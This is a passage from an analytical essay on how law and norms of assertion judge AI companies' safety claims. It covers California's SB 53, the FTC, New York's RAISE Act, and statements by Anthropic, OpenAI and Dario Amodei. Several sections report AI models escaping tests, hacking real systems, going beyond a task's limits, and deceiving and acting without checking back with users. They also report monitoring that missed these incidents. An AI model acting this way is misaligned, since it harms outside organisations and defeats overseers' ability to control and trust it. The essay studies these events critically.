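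The FTC has applied the rule to AI products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The FTC's powers cover deceptive practices in commerce generally, not only paid advertisements, so a company couldn't avoid the rule just by making the claim on stage at a launch event.

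### California's rule on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is aimed specifically at statements like the executive's. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025).

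Under SB 53, a frontier developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk ...". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety framework. The law exempts any statement "that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. "Our model can't help anyone make nerve gas" is clearly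 about such a risk, while "Our model gives sound medical advice" is not. Whether "Our model is safe" is about such a risk depends on the question the executive was answering.

Because the exception joins its two conditions with "and", a false or misleading statement has to meet both:

| The statement was | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| made in good faith | Exempt | Violation |
| made in bad faith | Violation | Violation |

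Sincerity alone therefore doesn't protect the executive in case 2, because a few demonstrations don't make it reasonable to tell the public that there is no risk of catastrophe. The exception does protect her in case 3, where she was both sincere and reasonable.

The exception matters only if the statement was false or misleading. In case 4 the claim is true and misleads nobody, so the company doesn't need it. Case 1 is less clear. The claim is true, but a prosecutor could argue that it misled the public into thinking the company had tested the model. If a court agreed, the exception wouldn't help, because it wasn't reasonable to give that impression.

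The legislature added the exception late, along with other concessions to the bill's opponents. It dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

### Penalties and enforcement

Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, and only from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, and the company pays it rather than the executive who made the statement. A smaller frontier developer also breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under SB 53.

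Violations are also hard for the state to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The Attorney General has to depend on press reports, tips and suspicion. Employees may be the best source, since they know what testing the company did. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they can now report false or misleading statements about a large developer's safety framework.

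The summary of Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53 a year after it passed, mentions no penalties. It describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy.

The definitions in California's SB 53 were too narrow to cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

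### Whether the rule discourages candour

Critics object that SB 53 gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. A company can't make a misleading statement on a subject it never mentions, so a cautious lawyer might tell the executive to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. Large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but their executives don't have to give interviews.

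Omnicare made a similar objection to liability for opinions, and Kagan rejected it. She argued that sellers have strong incentives to talk about their products, and that similar rules hadn't stopped merchants from offering useful opinions. A company can also protect itself by explaining its grounds or admitting its doubts. She wrote that it would be "all to the good" if the rule discouraged misleading opinions.

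This answer works well for reassurances but less well for warnings. A company can attract customers by saying that its model is safe, but seldom by saying that terrorists might find it useful. If the law makes both kinds of statement slightly riskier, companies will probably give up the warnings first.

The exception reduces the problem, because a sincere and reasonable warning is exempt even if it turns out to be exaggerated. An executive with only a vague worry can say that it is vague. Executives still can't be sure what a court would call reasonable, and that may well make some of them say less than they should. This is a reason to keep the exception and to require companies to publish their assessments, but it isn't a strong reason to let them mislead people.

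### Other states and ChatGPT

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the version that the legislature sent to the governor banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

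Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments reduced the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that breaks the law repeatedly risks a larger penalty in New York than in California. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

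States can also use older laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

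Most harms of this kind fall outside SB 53, because they happen to one person at a time. States usually bring such cases under consumer-protection laws, many of which don't require proof that the company meant to deceive. Under a law like that, OpenAI couldn't win just by showing that its executives sincerely thought ChatGPT was safe. The states would still have to prove that the company told the public something false or misleading.

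### Legal tests and norms of assertion

The table shows how the main tests apply to the three cases in which the executive is sincere but either has poor grounds or is wrong.

| Legal test | Case 1: poor grounds, true | Case 2: poor grounds, false | Case 3: good grounds, false | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit (*Derry v Peek*) | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Belief norm |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Not liable | Liable if someone relied on it and suffered a loss | Not liable | Reasonable-belief norm |
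| SB 53 | Violation only if misleading | Violation | Exempt | Reasonable-belief norm, with belief required |
| Section 11, "We believe it's safe" | Misleading, but perhaps no loss | Liable unless the document makes the poor grounds clear | Not liable | Reasonable-belief norm, unless the company discloses its grounds |
| FTC's reasonable-basis rule | Violation | Violation | No violation of this rule | Reasonable-belief norm |
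| Section 11, a flat statement of fact | Not liable | Company liable | Company liable | Truth norm |

None of these tests requires the speaker to know that her claim is true. In case 6, where her report contained another model's results but her own model happened to be safe, she would break the knowledge norm, but nobody would have much reason to sue.

Most of the tests also treat cases 1 and 2 differently, although the executive was equally careless in both. One reason is that private lawsuits exist mainly to compensate people, and nobody has suffered a loss in case 1. The FTC can act in either case because a regulator that wants to prevent harm doesn't need to wait for a loss.

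The law can also be harsher than ethics. Under Section 11, a company may have to pay for a false statement of fact in its registration statement even if nobody could have known it was false, so liability doesn't imply that anyone there behaved badly. Congress decided that the company should bear such losses rather than the investors who relied on the document, and the threat of liability gives companies a reason to check what they say.

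Elsewhere the law is more lenient than ethics, sometimes deliberately. Herschell worried that judges would do harm by calling careless people fraudulent, because fraud is a serious accusation. An executive who wins a deceit case because she was sincere has shown that she didn't commit fraud, but not that she was justified in calling the model safe.

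## Applying the tests to statements by AI companies

The example of the invented executive specified her beliefs, her evidence and the facts about her model. Outsiders judging a real speaker must rely on public documents, which seldom show what the speaker believed. This section therefore gives each speaker the benefit of the doubt under the belief norm. The documents are more useful for applying the other norms, which depend on whether the claim was true and how good the grounds for it were.

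### Anthropic on catastrophic risk

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models. The report covers the models that the company had on July 15, including Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The report's longest argument is about misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was very low, but wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low". In February it had rated the risk "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating because of recent incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

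This claim is much narrower than "our models are safe". As the blogger Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic counts only catastrophic harm from behaviour that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes such as sloppy code don't count. The claim is also vague, because "low" could mean a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, because in tests they are bad at reasoning without showing it and at disguising what they do. Another is that the model is very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour in most situations. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

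Many of these claims stand or fall together. Anthropic accepts that if its models are in fact good at acting covertly, several of its other claims fail too. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a 1% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is good at hiding what it does, and that in this case both figures are really 50%. The overall chance is then

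0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 1.3%.

That is about thirteen times higher, even though the model probably can't hide anything.

There is also evidence against the safeguards. Anthropic relies partly on automated monitoring to catch misbehaving models. Mowshowitz objects that the company didn't notice the three break-ins it disclosed in July until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

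Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. None of this was catastrophic, and the model was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. But the incident is some evidence that the model doesn't reliably stay within the limits of a task.

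METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or had good safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

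The reviewers' agreement isn't an independent check of the facts, since they worked only from Anthropic's own report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions.

If METR's best guess is right, Anthropic's claim satisfies the truth norm, but whether it satisfies the knowledge norm is much less clear. A company whose methods might well have missed a higher risk doesn't know from those methods that the risk is low. It could still know this if it understood its models' limits well enough to be sure they couldn't cause a catastrophe, but METR offered only a best guess.

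Under the reasonable-belief norm, whether a safety claim passes depends on the reason given for it. Going by METR's review, an executive would have decent grounds for saying "The risk is low because our models aren't capable enough yet" but not for saying "The risk is low because our models are well aligned." Anthropic's argument relies on both kinds of reason, since its claim about covert action concerns what the models can't do. Lackey requires only that an assertion rest at least partly on what makes it reasonable for the speaker to believe, so Anthropic could meet her norm even if the rest of its argument failed. Its statement falls somewhere between cases 1 and 4. It is probably true, and its grounds are far better than a few demonstrations, but they don't rule out the danger.

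If the risk was low in July only because the models weren't capable enough, Anthropic can't repeat the claim about a much more capable model without new evidence. Such evidence is getting harder to collect. In discussing Model 2, Anthropic admitted it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities.

By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced that it would give independent evaluators more information, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Better access would let METR check more of what Anthropic says, but it wouldn't by itself resolve the objection that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk.

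### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same report also addresses the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to manage the risks. Here the company hedged less, writing that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that Anthropic let METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

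Combining the two versions gives "AI hasn't doubled the speed of our research, but it's plausible that it has", which clashes in much the same way as Moore's sentence about dogs. A speaker who calls something plausible can't claim to know it is false, so by the company's own account the public statement didn't meet the knowledge norm, though it may still have been true.

The difference also does not show that anyone was insincere. The company's best guess was that the factor was below 2, and Mandelkern and Dorst would say that people may often assert their best guess. The private estimate supported "probably not yet", but the public version left out "probably". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader who sees "not yet" is likely to assume a larger one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

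METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also reached a mixed conclusion on the wider issue. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public text.

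Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy on scaling up models, responded in November to a further METR assessment by writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". This is less informative than the sentence in the public report, but easier to defend.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR does disclose its uncertainty, saying that 1.3 times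 or three times wouldn't have been a surprise.

### OpenAI on a model it withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the new version to be much better at working without human help. That makes both faults more worrying, because fewer people would be watching.

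OpenAI was claiming that the model had failed to meet the company's own standard. This is like the reading of "safe" as meaning only that a model passed the company's tests. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, so it is in an excellent position to know the result, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the claim was false. On that evidence, the statement satisfies all four norms. Listeners can also reasonably accept such a statement on less evidence than they would need for a reassurance, because a company has an obvious motive to exaggerate its successes and hardly any to invent a failure that prevents a launch.

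The word "quite" is harder to assess. It suggests that the model narrowly missed the bar, while "high levels of deception" sounds like a larger failure. Neither phrase includes a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants "to make sure our model development is safe", both inside the company and when it ships models to users. She stated an aim and did not say that development inside OpenAI is already safe, though a listener could take it that way.

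The decision also affects what people will infer from later releases. If they know that OpenAI withholds models that miss its standard, they will naturally assume that the models it releases have met it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the release alone doesn't show that this version is less deceptive, because a company can also get a model to pass by lowering the standard. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless to them, and Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in its August report.

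Descriptions of what a model can do don't help with this comparison. OpenAI had called Astra "state-of-the-art" in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and both versions could deserve that description whether or not they deceive people. To support the inference that the newer model is safer, OpenAI would need to report how both versions did on the same tests for deception and whether the pass mark had changed.

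### Dario Amodei on biological weapons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a less guarded statement in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety during the past year at a cost to its business. One item began, "We have very strong biological safeguards on our models".

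Most readers would take "very strong" to mean that the models' help with making a biological weapon is very hard to get, although the sentence describes only the safeguards and leaves open whether the models could give such help. Amodei said Anthropic had the safeguards because it had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help people with such work, and because it had detected and blocked some possible attempts at misuse.

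The trials are a good reason to build safeguards, but they don't show that the safeguards work. The blocked attempts are better evidence, but they don't show how many attempts got through, which could be one or several hundred for a company that has blocked 90.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors may be less likely than anonymous customers to want a weapon, but the classifiers couldn't have blocked requests from any who did.

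The gap had closed before Amodei wrote, so it doesn't make his present-tense claim false. It is a bigger problem for the claim if readers take him to be describing the whole year, because the filters were off for contractors for roughly half of it. Anthropic had already disclosed the gap in its August report, but someone who read only his reply wouldn't learn of it.

Whether the claim meets the truth norm depends on what counts as "very strong", which the sentence doesn't define. Anthropic can easily know that its classifiers are running, but to know that they are very strong, it would need results from skilled people who tried hard to get past them. It may well have such results, so it would be unfair to conclude that Amodei broke the reasonable-belief norm. But his two reasons don't show that he met it, and a reader who wanted to rely on the claim would have to ask him for more evidence.

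In the same reply, Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes by Anthropic. One concerned a letter in which the company told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had set them up wrongly.

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but what they did there may still be evidence about their goals. If a bank leaves its vault open by mistake and a clerk empties it, people will still draw conclusions about the clerk. Those conclusions would be much weaker if the bank had told him the money was fake. Anthropic explains that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation, so the letter had some support.

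There was also evidence on the other side. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment because of incidents like these. It may have done so only because it had failed to notice them, but if not, the higher rating is hard to reconcile with denying that they were evidence of misalignment. In the UK tests, the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain those nine runs.

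According to Calvin, Anthropic later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed it "could have been handled better". In Kvanvig's terms, this sounds like taking back having said something, as Billy Bob did with his tabloid headline. It leaves open whether Amodei thinks the claim was false, which members of Congress who had relied on the letter would also want to know.

### Rewriting "Our model is safe"

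In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so companies couldn't make every claim checkable however they worded it. But a company can still make clear what it has and hasn't established.

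Some companies already do part of this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They specified that this finding applied to the models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by METR.

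The invented executive could do something similar. Suppose she now has the results from both of her test teams, and the attempts were realistic and independent of one another. Instead of "Our model is safe", she could say:

> "In March our testers tried to get instructions for making nerve gas from the version we're releasing today, with its filters on. It refused all 3,000 attempts in English. A model that failed once in 1,000 such attempts would have had about a 5% chance of refusing them all. In 1,000 attempts in less common languages, it gave dangerous help four times. We won't offer it in those languages until we have fixed the problem and tested it again. We haven't tested whether it can help with other weapons, and people may try things we didn't think of. Our head of testing ran these tests, and an outside reviewer has seen the full results. If we learn that any of this is wrong or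 misleading, we'll publish a correction within two days and send it to everyone here."

She can know that each of her statements about the tests is true. She mentions the 5% chance to show listeners how strong the English result is, without presenting it as the probability that the model is safe. She mentions the four failures because anyone who heard only about the 3,000 refusals would get a false impression. She names her sources because she didn't do the work herself.

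The shorter statement "We believe our model is safe" would leave all of this out. Her marketing staff may object that nobody will listen to such a long statement, and newspapers will shorten it. "Chatbot refused 3,000 requests for nerve gas recipes" would be an accurate headline, though a careful newspaper would mention the other languages in the first paragraph. If a newspaper runs the headline "Chatbot is safe", she can point out that she never said so.

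Her last sentence is a promise, so people can hold her to it. But she can correct only the mistakes that somebody finds. Anthropic came across its fourth incident while it was collecting records to share with METR. So she should also name the people who will keep looking for failures after the launch, and let them publish what they find without asking her first.
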